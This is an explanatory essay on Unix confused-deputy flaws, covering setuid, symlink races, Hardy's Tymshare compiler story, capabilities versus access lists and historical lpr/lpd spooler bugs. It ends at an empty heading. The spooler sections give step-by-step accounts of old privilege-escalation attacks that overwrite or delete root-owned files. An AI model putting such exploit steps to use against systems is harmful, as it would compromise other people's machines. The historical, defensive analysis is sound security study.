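# Setuid programs, symlink races and temporary-file attacks: Unix confused deputies and what they predict for command-running agents

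## How can a Unix program have more power over files than the person who runs it?

Unix is an operating system that Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie began building at Bell Laboratories around 1969. Linux, macOS and the BSD systems all follow its design. Because many people shared one machine, Unix had to protect each person's files from other users. The kernel, the core of the system, controls the disks and other hardware and enforces this protection. When a program tries to open a file, the kernel checks whether the person running the program has permission.

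A program can therefore usually do what its user can do and no more. But programs that change passwords, deliver mail or queue documents for a printer need access to files that ordinary users cannot touch, so they are designed to run with somebody else's authority, usually the administrator's. For decades users have exploited this by giving such programs file names whose meaning they controlled, making the programs read, overwrite or delete files that the users could not. Norm Hardy named this pattern the confused deputy when writing about a compiler with the same weakness.

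### Users, permission bits and root

Unix identifies each user by a number, the user ID, and marks every new file with the ID of its creator, who becomes its owner. Each file also has permission bits. *On the Security of UNIX* (Ritchie, 1977) lists nine that control ordinary access: read, write and execute permission for the owner, the same three for members of the owner's group, and the same three for everyone else. A file listing shows them in that order, so `-rw-r--r--` means that the owner may read and write the file and others may only read it. The kernel compares the user ID of the process (a running program) with the file's owner and applies one of the three sets.

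Directories have the same permission bits as files, but the bits have different meanings. Execute permission on a directory lets a process look up a name in it, and write permission lets a process create and delete entries. Deleting a file therefore requires write permission on the directory that lists it, but not on the file itself.

The kernel skips the permission check for user ID 0, which belongs to root, the administrator's account or "super-user". *The UNIX Time-Sharing System* (Ritchie and Thompson, 1974) gives a practical reason: programs that save and reload the whole file system had to work "without unwanted interference from the protection system". Ritchie later called the notion of a super-user "a theoretical, and usually practical, blemish on any protection scheme".

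Linux now divides root's power into separate units called capabilities, but according to the Linux manual's *path_resolution(7)*, the relevant one still overrides every file permission check, except that root cannot execute a file on which nobody has execute permission. Bishop (1987) gives an example of the problems this causes in *How To Write a Setuid Program*. Programs of the time often claimed a resource by creating a lock file that nobody was allowed to write, so that a second program's attempt to create it would fail. If the second program ran as root, the attempt succeeded and the lock did nothing. Code that runs as root therefore can't rely on the kernel's permission checks to limit what it does for a user, and has to enforce any limits itself.

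### Changing one line of a file

Unix lists its users in a text file, `/etc/passwd`, with one line for each. In a sample from *Unix System Security Issues* (Knox and Bowden, 1988), each line holds a login name, an encrypted password, a user ID and some personal details, and root, the administrator, has the user ID 0. Everyone has to be able to read this file, because ordinary commands use it to translate user IDs into login names. Only root may write to it, because a user who could edit it could change his own user ID to 0 and log in as root.

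Suppose that Mike, an ordinary user, wants a new password. He is entitled to change the password in his own line of the password file, but permission bits apply to whole files, so they cannot let him write only that line. Newer systems have moved the encrypted passwords to a separate file, as Lettieri (2023) explained in *Notes on "On the Security of UNIX" by D. M. Ritchie*, and only root can read that file. Mike has the same problem there, and he also cannot read the entry he needs to change.

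Ritchie's answer was the set-user-ID bit, or setuid bit. Bell Laboratories applied for a patent on it in July 1973, which was granted in January 1979. The patent, *Protection of data file contents* (Ritchie, 1979), uses the example of a file that records how much computer time each user has consumed. Each user should be able to see only their own record. Ritchie noted that more elaborate schemes could solve the access problem in general, but he judged them too complex to have found wide acceptance, so he proposed adding a single bit to program files. The owner of the records writes a small program that reads them, then sets the bit on that program. When another user runs the program, the kernel treats the process as if the owner were running it, so the process can open the file. The program then checks who started it and returns only that user's record.

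The program now controls who may see which record, while the kernel's rules are no finer than before. That control is only as reliable as the program's code.

The password command, `passwd`, works in the same way. Root owns the program file and the setuid bit is on, so the process has root's authority whoever starts it. Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, set out the steps that the SunOS and HP/UX versions followed:

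1. Open the password file, read the user's entry and close the file again.
2. Create a temporary file in the same directory.
3. Open the password file a second time and copy it into the temporary file, with the changed entry in place of the old one.
4. Close both files and rename the temporary file so that it becomes the password file.

Mike replaces the entire file, including every other user's line, through a program that has root's power at each step. The kernel does not restrict him to his own line.

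### Real and effective user IDs

Every process has more than one user ID, so the kernel can give Mike's process root's power and still keep track of him. The real user ID identifies the person who started the process, and the kernel uses the effective user ID for permission checks. The two are equal for most programs. When a process starts a setuid program, the effective ID changes to that of the program file's owner and the real ID stays the same, as the Linux manual's *execve(2)* specifies. When Mike runs `passwd`, the process therefore has his ID as its real ID and root's ID, 0, as its effective ID.

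A process also has a saved ID, which is a copy of the effective ID made when the program started. A setuid program can temporarily drop its special authority by switching its effective ID to the real ID, then regain it by switching to the saved ID. Linux checks file permissions against a fourth ID, the filesystem user ID, but this changes automatically with the effective ID, and the Linux manual's *credentials(7)* describes the result as the same as on other Unix systems.

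A setuid program need not run as root. Ritchie and Thompson pointed out that any user can set the setuid bit on his own file without asking an administrator, and the program then runs with that user's authority. Bishop recommended using this to limit damage. If games run as a special user "games" instead of root, a player who breaks out of one can harm only the other games, not the whole machine. Truscott and Ellis (1981), in *On the Correctness of Set-User-ID programs*, gave the same advice about the Usenet news program they ran at Duke University.

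Opinions of setuid have always been mixed, often within the same document. Bishop wrote that setuid programs "explicitly violate the protection scheme designed into UNIX", but also that many systems would be quite unusable without them. *Privileged Programs*, a set of lecture slides from Columbia University, lists setuid as a major step towards least privilege (the principle that each program should have only the power it needs) and, in the next line, as a serious risk if misused. Setuid can be both useful and dangerous. Without it, an administrator would have to change every password by hand or open the password file to everyone.

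Ritchie himself warned about the dangers of setuid in a security paper that Lettieri traces to the 1975 manual for the sixth edition of Unix, about two years after the patent application. He warned that if others can write to a setuid program file, they can copy another program over it, and the copy will run with the owner's power. He also warned about setuid programs "not sufficiently careful of what is fed into them", citing an old version of the `mail` command that could be made to write to a file of the sender's choosing. That version is long gone, but Lettieri considers the techniques behind the attack, misuse of program arguments and of file links, still valid.

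### Daemons

Some programs have root's power without a setuid bit. A daemon is a program that runs in the background, often from boot, and waits for work. If the boot process starts it as root, its real and effective user IDs are both 0. Print queues and mail delivery commonly rely on daemons, as does the `at` command, which schedules a user's commands for later. In Bishop's description, `at` leaves the commands in a spool directory (a holding area for pending jobs), and a daemon runs them at the scheduled time.

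A daemon can't tell from its real user ID whose request it is handling, as a setuid program can. When Mike runs `passwd`, its real ID is Mike's, but the daemon's real ID is root's, so its code has to infer the requester from something else. The `at` daemon relied on the owner of the file in the spool directory, which turned out to be unsafe. A common precaution is to create a child process, switch it to the requester's identity and only then run the requested program.

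Daemons may also need root for reasons unrelated to files. Lettieri's example is a web server, which traditionally had to run as root to use network port 80 and so could also wipe out the file system. Linux capabilities divide root's powers into separate privileges, but they help only where administrators use them.

### From a name to a file

Programs mostly refer to files by path names, such as `/home/mike/notes/today`. The kernel has to turn that text into a particular file on the disk, a procedure known as path resolution, and it does so one component at a time. Say that `notes` is a symbolic link, a small file that contains another path, in this case `/srv/shared`. A process that opens the name above sets off the following walk:

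1. The path begins with a slash, so the kernel starts at the root directory. (A path without the slash would start in the process's working directory.)
2. It checks that the process may search the root directory, looks up `home` and finds a directory.
3. It does the same in `/home` for `mike`.
4. In `/home/mike` it looks up `notes` and finds a symbolic link. It sets the remaining component aside and resolves `/srv/shared`, with the same checks on the way.
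5. In `/srv/shared` it looks up `today`, the last component. A missing entry is not necessarily an error here, since the process may be about to create the file.
6. It compares the process's user ID with the owner and permission bits of `today`.

If `today` were itself a symbolic link, most requests would follow it to its target, but a few, such as `lstat`, would report on the link itself. Linux follows at most 40 links in a single path.

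The kernel checks each step of a path against the identity of the process, regardless of what Mike wants or is allowed to do. He owns `/home/mike`, so he can replace `notes` with a link to `/root`, a directory that is closed to him. If he then tries to open `/home/mike/notes/today` himself, the kernel denies him access. If he gives the same path to a setuid-root program, every check passes, and the program opens root's file named `today`.

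A hard link is a second directory entry for the same file. A Unix directory entry holds only a name and the number of an i-node, the record that stores the file's owner, permission bits and the location of its contents. Two entries with the same number are therefore two names for one file. Ritchie and Thompson stressed that all links to a file have equal status, so none is the original, and the file disappears only when its last link does. A hard link cannot refer to a file on another file system, and ordinary users cannot make hard links to directories. Symbolic links have neither restriction, and their targets need not exist.

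Neither sort of link changes the permissions on its target. On a traditional Unix, Mike could give `/etc/passwd` a second name in his own directory and still be unable to write to the file. But he would now have a harmless-looking name for it in a place he controls.

When a process opens a file, the kernel returns a file descriptor, a small integer that the process uses instead of the file's name for later reads and writes. According to the Linux manual's *open(2)*, the descriptor is unaffected if somebody later removes the path or makes it refer to another file. Bishop and Dilger compared path names to indirect pointers, which somebody can redirect at any intermediate step, and descriptors to direct pointers. If a program uses the same path name twice, the kernel looks it up twice and may reach a different file the second time.

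A program also passes its open descriptors, and the access they give, to the programs it starts. Bishop warned that if a setuid program has a confidential file open as descriptor 9 and then starts a program of the user's choosing, that program can read the file through descriptor 9, even if it runs without any special identity.

### Shared directories

Unix provides `/tmp`, a directory for temporary files in which everyone may create entries. Ordinarily, this would also let everyone delete or rename each other's files there. The sticky bit prevents this by allowing only the file's owner, the directory's owner or root to remove or rename a file in the directory, according to NetBSD's *sticky(7)*. Oracle's *Sticky Bit* shows `/tmp` listed as `drwxrwxrwt`, where the final `t` marks the bit. The name comes from an earlier use, when the bit kept frequently used programs in the swap area on disk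 after they had finished.

The sticky bit protects only entries that already exist, so any user can still create a file or a symbolic link in `/tmp` under a name that another program will use later. In 1981, Truscott and Ellis described publicly writable directories as "almost totally insecure" and advised programmers to avoid them.

### What the caller controls

Like any new program, a setuid program inherits most of the attributes of the process that started it, and that process is run by the user whose power the program is supposed to limit. Truscott and Ellis compiled an early list of the resulting pitfalls, and Bishop compiled a fuller one.

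Mike sets the arguments, working directory, environment and open descriptors before the program begins, so careful code can check or replace them in its first few lines. The directories he can write to are a harder problem, because he can keep changing their contents while the program runs. They are also a problem for a daemon that starts at boot, which inherits nothing from Mike but may well look up names in a directory where he can create files.

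| What the caller influences | How it reaches the program | What it can change | What the program's author can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | The caller passes them as text at the start | Which file the program works on. The `passwd` that Bishop and Dilger examined accepted the name of the password file as an argument | Check each one against what the real user may do |
| Working directory | The process inherits it | The file that any path without a leading slash refers to | Move to a known directory, or use only paths that begin with a slash |
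| Environment (named text settings such as `PATH`, the list of directories to search for commands) | The caller passes it at the start | Which program runs when the code starts another by its short name | Truscott and Ellis: cut it down to a `PATH` of two system directories. Bishop: also use full path names |
| Open descriptors | They stay open by default when a new program starts | Which files are already open, and whether any descriptors are free. An early `su`, the command for becoming root, gave the caller root's power if it could not open the password file | Close those the program does not need, and stop when an open fails |
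| Default permissions for new files (the umask) and signals | The process inherits the umask; the caller can send signals during the run | Whether others can write to the files the program creates, and whether it stops halfway through an update | Set the umask explicitly, and ignore signals where the system allows it |
| Contents of directories the caller can write | The kernel reads them afresh at every path resolution | Which file a name leads to, possibly a different one each time | Nothing that lasts, if done only at the start |

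## What is a confused deputy, and which Unix flaws count as one?

The term comes from an accident in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy called his account "a nearly true story", with inessential details changed. Tymshare did not run Unix, but Hardy wrote that its operating system protected files much as Unix did.

### The compiler and the billing file

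Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. Users started it by typing `RUN (SYSX)FORT` and could name a file to receive debugging output. The staff also made the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to `(SYSX)STAT`, a file name they put in its code. To let it write there whoever ran it, they marked the compiler's program file with a "home files license", which allowed a program to write to files in its own home directory, in this case SYSX.

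SYSX also held the billing information, in `(SYSX)BILL`. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had the licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The compiler's job did not involve the billing file, but some retellings change this detail. In UT Austin's lecture slides, *The Confused Deputy*, the compiler keeps the billing file up to date. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) simplifies the story in the same way and notes in a footnote that the point is the same.

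The detail does affect which repairs look adequate. In Hardy's version, a licence for the statistics file alone would have saved the billing records, but a user could still have named `(SYSX)STAT` as the debugging file and ruined the statistics. Hardy reminded anyone looking for other solutions that this file needs protection too. Narrowing the licence would therefore have limited the damage without removing the flaw.

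### The repairs Hardy rejected

Hardy did not blame the code that wrote the debugging output. He considered three checks that its author might have added, and found a reason against each:

- Refuse any name in another directory. Users have good reasons to send output to other directories.
- Refuse any name in SYSX. The directory did not exist under that name when the author wrote the code. Some people also had legitimate access to SYSX and might want their output there.
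- Refuse `(SYSX)BILL`. SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to change the compiler each time the staff added one.

All of these try to tell from a file's name whether this user may write to the file, but the name does not contain that information. On Unix, links make the name even less reliable.

According to Hardy, the debugging code was correct when its author wrote it and became wrong when the staff added the licence. To notice this, they would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file, and even then the right correction was unclear. Changing the operating system's rules didn't solve the problem either, because each new clause that let programs open more files created holes in previously secure programs, and each new restriction broke legitimate ones. When Hardy last wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and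 "or"s.

### Authority from two sources

Hardy explained that the compiler "runs with authority stemming from two sources". One was the user, because any program a user ran could use that user's files, and the other was the licence. The compiler needed the licence to write the statistics and the user's authority to write the debugging output, but it could not specify which one applied when it asked to open a file.

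The setuid bit replaces the effective user ID, whereas Tymshare's licence added to the user's authority. This difference hardly matters for programs that run as root, because root can open every user's files.

Miller and colleagues called this condition ambient authority, defined as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". Their example is the Unix `open` call, in which a program supplies a path but does not choose a credential, and the request succeeds or fails. They compared this to a world of doors without keys, where each door opens by itself for people who are allowed through.

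Tymshare added a system call to "switch hats", which let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. The compiler could then open the debugging file with the user's authority, so a request for `(SYSX)BILL` would fail. This solved the original problem, but Hardy reported that some applications soon needed more than two authorities. Some kinds of authority in the system did not concern files, and he saw no obvious way to extend the call to them. The fix also required changes in more than one part of the system.

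Unix has its own version of the hat switch, since a setuid program can change its effective user ID to the real one and back. Hardy's objections to the hat switch largely apply here too. A setuid program switches between two identities, but a daemon that serves many users has to take on each user's identity in turn. The chosen identity applies to everything the process does until it switches again, so if a programmer forgets to switch before a single `open`, that call uses the more powerful identity by default.

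### Hardy's answer: capabilities

Hardy proposed that programs should stop referring to files by name and use capabilities. A capability is a reference to an object that also carries the permission to use it, and a program cannot forge one. (Linux capabilities, the separate units of root's power, share little more than the word.) With capabilities, the compiler would work like this:

1. The staff give the compiler a capability for the statistics file.
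2. A user who wants debugging output passes the compiler a capability for the file that should receive it.
3. The compiler writes the statistics through the staff's capability and the debugging output through the user's.

A user who has no capability for the billing file cannot pass one on, and knowing the file's name does not help him. Unix file descriptors work in nearly the same way.

Hardy thought the underlying fault was that Tymshare needed one mechanism to tell the compiler which file to write and another to authorise the writing. Miller and colleagues turned this into a general property, "no designation without authority", meaning that a program cannot refer to an object without also holding the right to use it. In a system without this property, one party can supply the name and another the permission, and the deputy combines them.

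Removing ambient authority may not be enough to prevent a confused deputy. If a program holds several permissions and tries each one until a request succeeds, it can still open the billing file for the wrong person, as Tymshare's compiler did.

Hardy was senior architect at Key Logic, which built the KeyKOS operating system entirely on capabilities. He and his colleagues had feared that capabilities would fill most of the storage, but he reported that their systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones with access lists. The paper gives no measurements, and Hardy had a commercial interest in KeyKOS.

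### A test for Unix flaws

People often use the term for any privileged program that an attacker can abuse. In *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy* (2026), a thread that Miller started on a mailing list about capabilities, Alan Karp complained that many of the people he works with on the safety of AI agents think of it as a bug that makes a program access some resource. His own definition was: "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else." Jonathan Shapiro added that the deputy has no way to associate the permissions it intends to use with the resource, and Miller specified that this applies to systems without capabilities. Together with Hardy's account, this gives a test with three parts:

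1. The deputy holds authority over an object that its caller lacks.
2. The caller controls which object the deputy acts on.
3. The deputy cannot say, when it makes its request, whose authority it is using and for what.

In normal use, the `passwd` command has authority that Mike lacks, but it isn't confused, because Mike doesn't choose which file it writes. A setuid-root program that opens a path Mike supplied, while its effective user ID is still 0, meets all three conditions. The program could have switched to Mike's identity first, but the `open` request itself contains only the path and the kind of access, and nothing about Mike.

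A Trojan horse is a program that does something harmful without the knowledge of the person who runs it. The caller is the victim. He already has all the authority that the program uses, and the program's author chose which files it attacks. Hardy called Trojan horses the "companion problem" because they and confused deputies both depend on the user giving a program all his authority by running it. *Regulating Access to System Sensors in Cooperating Programs* (2018) also treats the two separately in its user study, which tested whether people could avoid confused deputies, Trojan horses and man-in-the-middle attacks.

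A flaw in the print command `lpr` looks more like a confused deputy, but the attacker replaced the program's instructions instead of directing it to an object. According to an advisory that CERT/CC, a US centre for security warnings, last revised in 1998, the BSD version did not check the length of its arguments properly. An overlong argument overwrote the program's stack (working memory that also records where execution should continue), and a carefully designed one made `lpr` run the attacker's commands, as root if `lpr` was setuid root. Those commands could use whatever authority the process had, including authority that the caller lacked. Having `lpr` switch temporarily to the caller's authority would not have helped, because the attacker's code could switch back.

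The remedy also differed. AUSCERT, the Australian team that first published the warning, offered a wrapper that rejected long arguments and recommended a limit of 32 characters for `lpr`. A length limit does not stop an attacker who gives a privileged program a short, valid name such as `(SYSX)BILL`, which has ten characters, or the attacks that misdirected `lpr` through links.

The hardest case to classify is a privileged program that picks its own file name. Suppose it always writes to `/tmp/report`, and Mike has put a symbolic link there to a file owned by root. Mike didn't supply the file name and may not even have started the program, but he controls which file it writes to, so "caller" has to include anyone who can change what a name refers to.

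In a temporary-file symlink attack, the program means to use its own authority on its own file, so explicitly choosing that authority would not prevent the attack. A plain `open` can't express that the authority is meant for a temporary file and not for whatever the link leads to. The case therefore fits Karp's and Shapiro's wording better than Hardy's description of a program with two masters. Counting it as a confused deputy is reasonable, as long as nobody expects that choosing which authority to use will fix every example.

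Other flaws from the early Unix literature can be sorted in the same way:

| Flaw | What the attacker controls | Confused deputy? |
|---|---|---|
| An old `mail` command could be made to write to a file of the sender's choosing | Which file the program writes | Yes |
| An early `su` gave the caller root's power if it could not open the password file | Whether an operation fails | No, he does not choose an object |
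| A setuid program leaves a confidential file open when it starts a program of the user's choosing | The program that receives the open file | No, the attacker's own program reads the file |
| Others can write to a setuid program's file | The deputy's code | No, he replaces the deputy |

### Formal definitions

Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, gave what they believed to be the first formal definition of a program that is free of such attacks. They designed a small programming language in which every memory cell has an owner and each part of a program runs with a fixed level of authority. One part is blank, and the attacker may fill it with any code. Take a cell that the attacker would like to change, and let *v* be its value after the program has run with the attacker's code. The cell is safe if at least one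 of these statements is true:

1. The cell would end up with the value *v* whatever code the attacker had supplied.
2. Some code, running alone with the attacker's authority, could have put *v* there.

If neither is true, the attacker influenced a cell in a way that he could not have changed it directly, and the program has a confused deputy.

Rajani and colleagues then wrote Hardy's compiler in this language. The caller stores a source program in one cell and a reference to the output cell in another, and the compiler reads both. Under access control, which checks authority at each write, the attack succeeds because the compiler is allowed to write to the billing file. Under their capability rules, it fails because the caller cannot obtain a reference to a cell he is not allowed to write, so he cannot pass one to the compiler.

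A symbolic link in a directory Mike controls is like the cell that holds the output reference, because Mike fills it in and the deputy follows it. But Unix lets Mike put the path of any file into the link, including files he can't open.

Capabilities did not stop every attack that fits the definition. A deputy may copy a value from a cell the attacker can write to into a protected cell, as when a web server passes hostile text to a database. The attacker's value may only decide which of two numbers the deputy writes to the protected cell. Or memory may already contain a reference to the protected cell in a place where the deputy will use it. In all these cases, the deputy does not get its access to the target from the attacker. Rajani and colleagues could rule out such attacks with capabilities alone only by restricting the language so much that, they conceded, it became useless for almost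 all practical purposes.

How much this counts against capabilities depends on the definition. If the attacker controls what the deputy writes but not where, the attack does not meet the three-part test. Karp made a similar distinction when he objected that confused deputies have nothing to do with badly sanitised input. Hardy's solution prevents the attack he described, but a program that writes dangerous content to the right file needs some other protection.

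Provenance tracking did stop all the attacks. The system labels each value with a lower bound on the trustworthiness of everyone whose data influenced it, and checks the label before each write. Rajani and colleagues proved that this works "unconditionally" if the labels also reflect which branches the program took. *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* (2026) points out that "unconditionally" applies only within their formal language. The method also blocks some harmless programs, including one that contains no attacker. Some influence is legitimate. For example, the size of a user's source file may properly affect his bill, so programmers have to be able to exempt code that is meant to act on a user's input.

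Some definitions are looser. In *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), a confused deputy occurs when a user sends a request to a deputy, which as a result exercises a privilege the user lacks. Read literally, this covers every successful run of `passwd`, because it does not require the user to choose the object the deputy acts on. MITRE's *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, concerns products that forward a request to an outside party without preserving its original source. That describes a network proxy better than Hardy's compiler.

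### Can access lists prevent the problem?

An access control list (ACL) belongs to an object and records who may do what with it. Heiser (2025), in *Object Capabilities*, calls the Unix permission bits "a compressed ACL", so the argument about ACLs applies to ordinary Unix files.

Hardy left it as an exercise for the reader to show that access lists do not solve the problem. One reason to doubt him is that access lists and capabilities can seem to be the same permissions stored differently. In a table of permissions with a row for each user and a column for each file, an access list holds a column and a set of capabilities holds a row. Miller and colleagues replied that the table leaves out how programs refer to files. A list stored with the file cannot also be the program's reference to it, so the system needs separate names, and anyone can supply a name. Rajani and colleagues later proved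 that access lists and capabilities are not equivalent if capabilities have the property of "no designation without authority".

*ACLs Don't* (Close, 2009), an HP Labs technical report, argues that access lists cannot produce correct decisions when more than two parties are involved, because necessary information is lost as messages pass between them. At Tymshare, for example, the operating system received the compiler's request but no record of who had chosen the file. The paper blames the same error for cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile web page makes a visitor's browser send requests with the visitor's login.

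Advocates of capabilities have critics too. Jerry Leichter, quoted in a 2015 mailing-list reply by Bill Frantz, admired the paper by Miller and colleagues but thought it "cheats a bit", because it answers complaints about capabilities by pointing to extensions of the model. Frantz admitted that the paper has "an overtone of annoyance". Peter Gutmann wrote in the same discussion that one could demolish myths about monorails or communism with carefully picked examples and solutions that need not work in practice. Neither remark shows how access lists would solve the compiler's problem. Gutmann does have a point about evidence, because Miller and colleagues compared the properties of security models and did not count flaws in working systems.

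Defenders of access control can also add the missing information. Java and Microsoft's .NET inspect the stack before a sensitive action to check that all the code responsible for it has sufficient authority. Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann (2007), in *Beyond stack inspection*, noted that this misses code that has finished and left the stack but can still influence what happens. Abadi, in *Access Control Based on Execution History*, proposed also considering the code that has already run, which requires a small amount of extra state. Rajani and colleagues add provenance tracking to access control. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) reaches a similar result by assuming that the system checks every access and correctly attributes every effect to the request that caused it.

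So Close and Hardy are right about a plain access list that the system checks using only the deputy's identity. Once the system also knows who influenced the request, the argument is about overhead and reliability. The deputy also can't always check the requester's permissions. Karp pointed out that just knowing them can violate policy or even the law, as with medical records in the United States.

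## How did print spoolers come to overwrite and delete files for their users?

A print spooler holds users' documents until a shared printer is free. In the Berkeley version of Unix, users queued a document with `lpr`, and a daemon, `lpd`, printed it when its turn came. `lpq` listed the queue and `lprm` removed jobs from it. Several manufacturers shipped this software, including its flaws, with their own systems.

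Each print job consists of a control file, which holds the user's name and printing options, and one or more data files, which hold the content (Powell and Mason, *LPRng*, 1995). The spooler keeps these files in a spool directory, under names that include a three-digit job number. For example, `dfA003h1` is a data file for job 3 from the machine `h1`.

Copying a long document into the spool directory takes time and disk space, so Berkeley's spoolers also let users queue a document without copying it. In 2.9BSD, according to the *Unix Programmer's Manual* entry *lpr(1)*, users could ask for a copy to protect the job from later changes to the file, and the `-r` option removed the file once it was in the queue. In later versions, the `-s` option put a symbolic link to the document in the spool directory.

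Links in the print queue could cause data loss even without an attacker. *lprm bug empties files* (clp, April 1983) reported that `lprm` emptied the user's original file if `lpr` had linked to it instead of copying it. This was not a confused deputy problem, because users lost their own files by cancelling their own print jobs.

### Why `lpr` ran as root

`lpr` had to read the user's document, which might be private, and write to the spool directory, which was writable only by the user and group `daemon`. FreeBSD's *Access control*, a chapter of the Berkeley spooler manual, explains that this restriction was meant to stop users from avoiding printing charges or removing other people's jobs.

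`lpr` was setuid root so that it could read any file it had to print. To stop Mike from printing other people's files, it first called `access`, which reports whether the real user may use a path, and then acted as root. `lpd` also had root's power. If the job contained a link, `lpd` opened the document later, possibly after Mike had logged out.

According to the same chapter, `lpd`, `lpq` and `lprm` needed root only to support printing over a network. In earlier versions, `lpd` ran as `daemon`.

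System V, AT&T's rival version of Unix, had a spooler called `lp` that ran under its own account, so it couldn't open private files, and users complained. Da Silva, in *Servere bug in lp(1)* (the misspelling is original), called this "a major boner" but pointed out that `cat file | lp` solved the problem. In that command, `cat` runs as the user, so it can open the file, and `lp` receives only the content.

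### Overwriting a file through an old link

The most serious of the `lpr` flaws let anyone who could print overwrite or create any file on the system and become its owner. 8lgm, a group that published security flaws, described it in an advisory dated 19 August 1991. Van der Linden (1994) forwarded the advisory to NetBSD's developers in March 1994, in *lpr(1) security bug from comp.security.unix*. 8lgm listed SunOS 4.1.1 and earlier, 4.3BSD, systems based on Berkeley's NET/2 release, and A/UX 2.0.1, Apple's Unix, as affected, and expected most other systems with the Berkeley spooler to have the flaw too. INCIBE's vulnerability database entry *CVE-1999-1102* (1999) adds Silicon Graphics' IRIX up to version 5.2.

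The cause was the job number. The printing protocol, the RFC Editor's *RFC 1179*, allows only the numbers 0 to 999, so `lpr` returned to the same file names after 1,000 jobs. If a link from an old job still had one of those names, `lpr` wrote through it. Suppose that Mike wants to replace the password file:

| Step | What happens | Whose authority the kernel applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mike asks `lpr` to print `/etc/passwd` through a link. `lpr` checks that he may read the file, which everyone may | Mike's |
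| 2 | `lpr` puts a link to `/etc/passwd` in the spool directory | Root's |
| 3 | Mike runs `lpr` until the job number comes round again. Failed requests count too | Root's, to update the number |
| 4 | Mike prints a file of his own. `lpr` opens the old name to store a copy, the kernel follows the link, and the copy replaces the content of `/etc/passwd` | Root's |
| 5 | `lpr` makes Mike the owner of the file it has just written, as it does with every data file | Root's |

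The link had to stay in the queue throughout, although the spooler normally deletes a job's files after printing. 8lgm didn't discuss this. Their sample run ended with an error when `lpr` could not rename a control file, presumably because the first job was still waiting.

Mike does not need luck or speed. In this version, the link leads to `/etc/passwd` from the start, so nothing changes between the check and the write. `lpr` correctly checked that Mike could read the file, but later used the same link to write to it. A confused deputy therefore doesn't need a race. Mike only needs to change something if he wants to overwrite a file he can't read. He then queues a readable file of his own and replaces it with a link to the target once `lpr` has accepted the job.

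The flaw meets all three parts of the test for a confused deputy. Root can write to the password file and Mike can't. Mike chose that file by asking to print it. `lpr` opened the data file with `creat`, which creates a file or, if the name already exists, empties the file it leads to. `creat` gave `lpr` no way to specify that the file had to be a new one in its own queue.

8lgm's patch replaced `creat` with an exclusive open, which fails if the name already exists. `lpr` could not have switched entirely to Mike's identity, because Mike can't create files in the spool directory. Running `lpr` as Mike with only the group `daemon` added would have protected the password file, much as a narrower licence would have protected Tymshare's billing records. But Mike could still have used `lpr` to overwrite other people's print jobs.

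In February 1995, *lpr/lpd problems* (Lawson, 1995) called the flaw "the famous old one". The flaw's CVE entry dates from the end of 1999 and has a severity score of only 2.1 out of 10, although 8lgm's demonstration ended with a root login.

### Deleting a file after printing

When a user asked `lpr` to remove a file after printing, `lpr` called `access` to check that the real user could write to the file's directory, which deletion requires. The spooler then deleted the file as root.

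Manufacturers had already issued patches for deletion flaws in the spooler. On 30 May 1991, Sun (1991) announced a patch because users could make `lpd` on SunOS 4.1 and 4.1.1 delete system files. Less than six weeks later, the US government's Computer Incident Advisory Capability (CIAC) warned in *New SunOS lpd Problem* (1991) that the patch had not removed every flaw and that administrators needed a newer one. Neither notice explained how the deletion worked, so it is unclear whether these were confused-deputy flaws. CIAC's installation instructions left `lpr`, `lpq`, `lprm` and `lpd` all setuid root. Lawson listed a later Sun patch for a combination of `lpr` options that could remove any file in the root directory.

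The clearest account comes from a July 1995 argument, partly on Bugtraq, a mailing list about security flaws. Zygo Blaxell, a system administrator at the University of Waterloo, had found that users could print or remove any file with the `lpr` in Slackware, a version of Linux. In a message that Aleph One (1995) forwarded in *Slackware questions*, Blaxell explained that `lpr` and `lpd` opened and removed files as root instead of as the user who requested the job.

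On 13 July, Aleph One posted a patch with a narrower explanation. `lpr` ignored the sticky bit, so in `/tmp` its check on the directory succeeded even for somebody else's file. The patch made `lpr` require that the user own the file if the sticky bit was set.

Four days later, Blaxell (1995), in *lpr(1) bug*, replied that the patch "doesn't fix the problem at all". Mike can create a directory without a sticky bit inside `/tmp`, then ask `lpr` to print a file from it through a link and remove the file afterwards. The checks correctly pass because Mike may delete anything in his own directory. While the printer is busy with a long document ahead of his, he replaces the directory with a symbolic link to `/etc`. The path he gave `lpr` now leads to a file in `/etc`, which the spooler deletes as root.

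Here the name does come to refer to a different file between the check and the use, but Mike still doesn't need luck, because he decides how long the printer is busy. Blaxell warned that moving the check closer to the deletion would leave a gap between the two.

Cy Schubert, another administrator, tried the attack on Slackware 2.2 and couldn't reproduce it. Blaxell answered that he had left out an option and that the attack needed both `-r` and `-s`. He wrote that there was also a flaw with `-r` alone, but it was a race condition and harder to exploit. Without a link in the queue, `lpr` copies the document and can delete the original straight away, so Mike has much less time.

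Blaxell wanted the spooler rewritten so that it never called `access`, or `stat`, which reports a file's owner and permissions. It would instead delete the file with the caller's privileges, and the kernel would check whether the caller could write to the directory that the path actually led to at that moment. In his example the deletion would fail, because Mike can't write to `/etc`. The kernel would also apply the sticky-bit rule, which Aleph One's patch tried to reproduce in its own code.

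He made one exception, for files in the spool directory, which the spooler has to remove with its own authority. The spooler therefore acts with both its own authority and its caller's, as Hardy's compiler did. The deletion flaw meets all three parts of the test. Using the caller's identity for the caller's file fixes this flaw, but not the overwriting flaw.

His proposal is harder to apply to a daemon. `lpd` has to get the requester's identity from the control file, and when a job comes from another machine, that file contains only what the other machine sent. In 1997 a programmer adapting `lpr` and `lpd` for Windows 95 reported, in *Security problems in the lpd protocol*, weaknesses that could make it possible to obtain, delete or create files on the system. He found them in the 4.4BSD source code and tested them on Slackware. IBM's AIX 4.1.5 seemed to be safe.

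### Printing files the user cannot read

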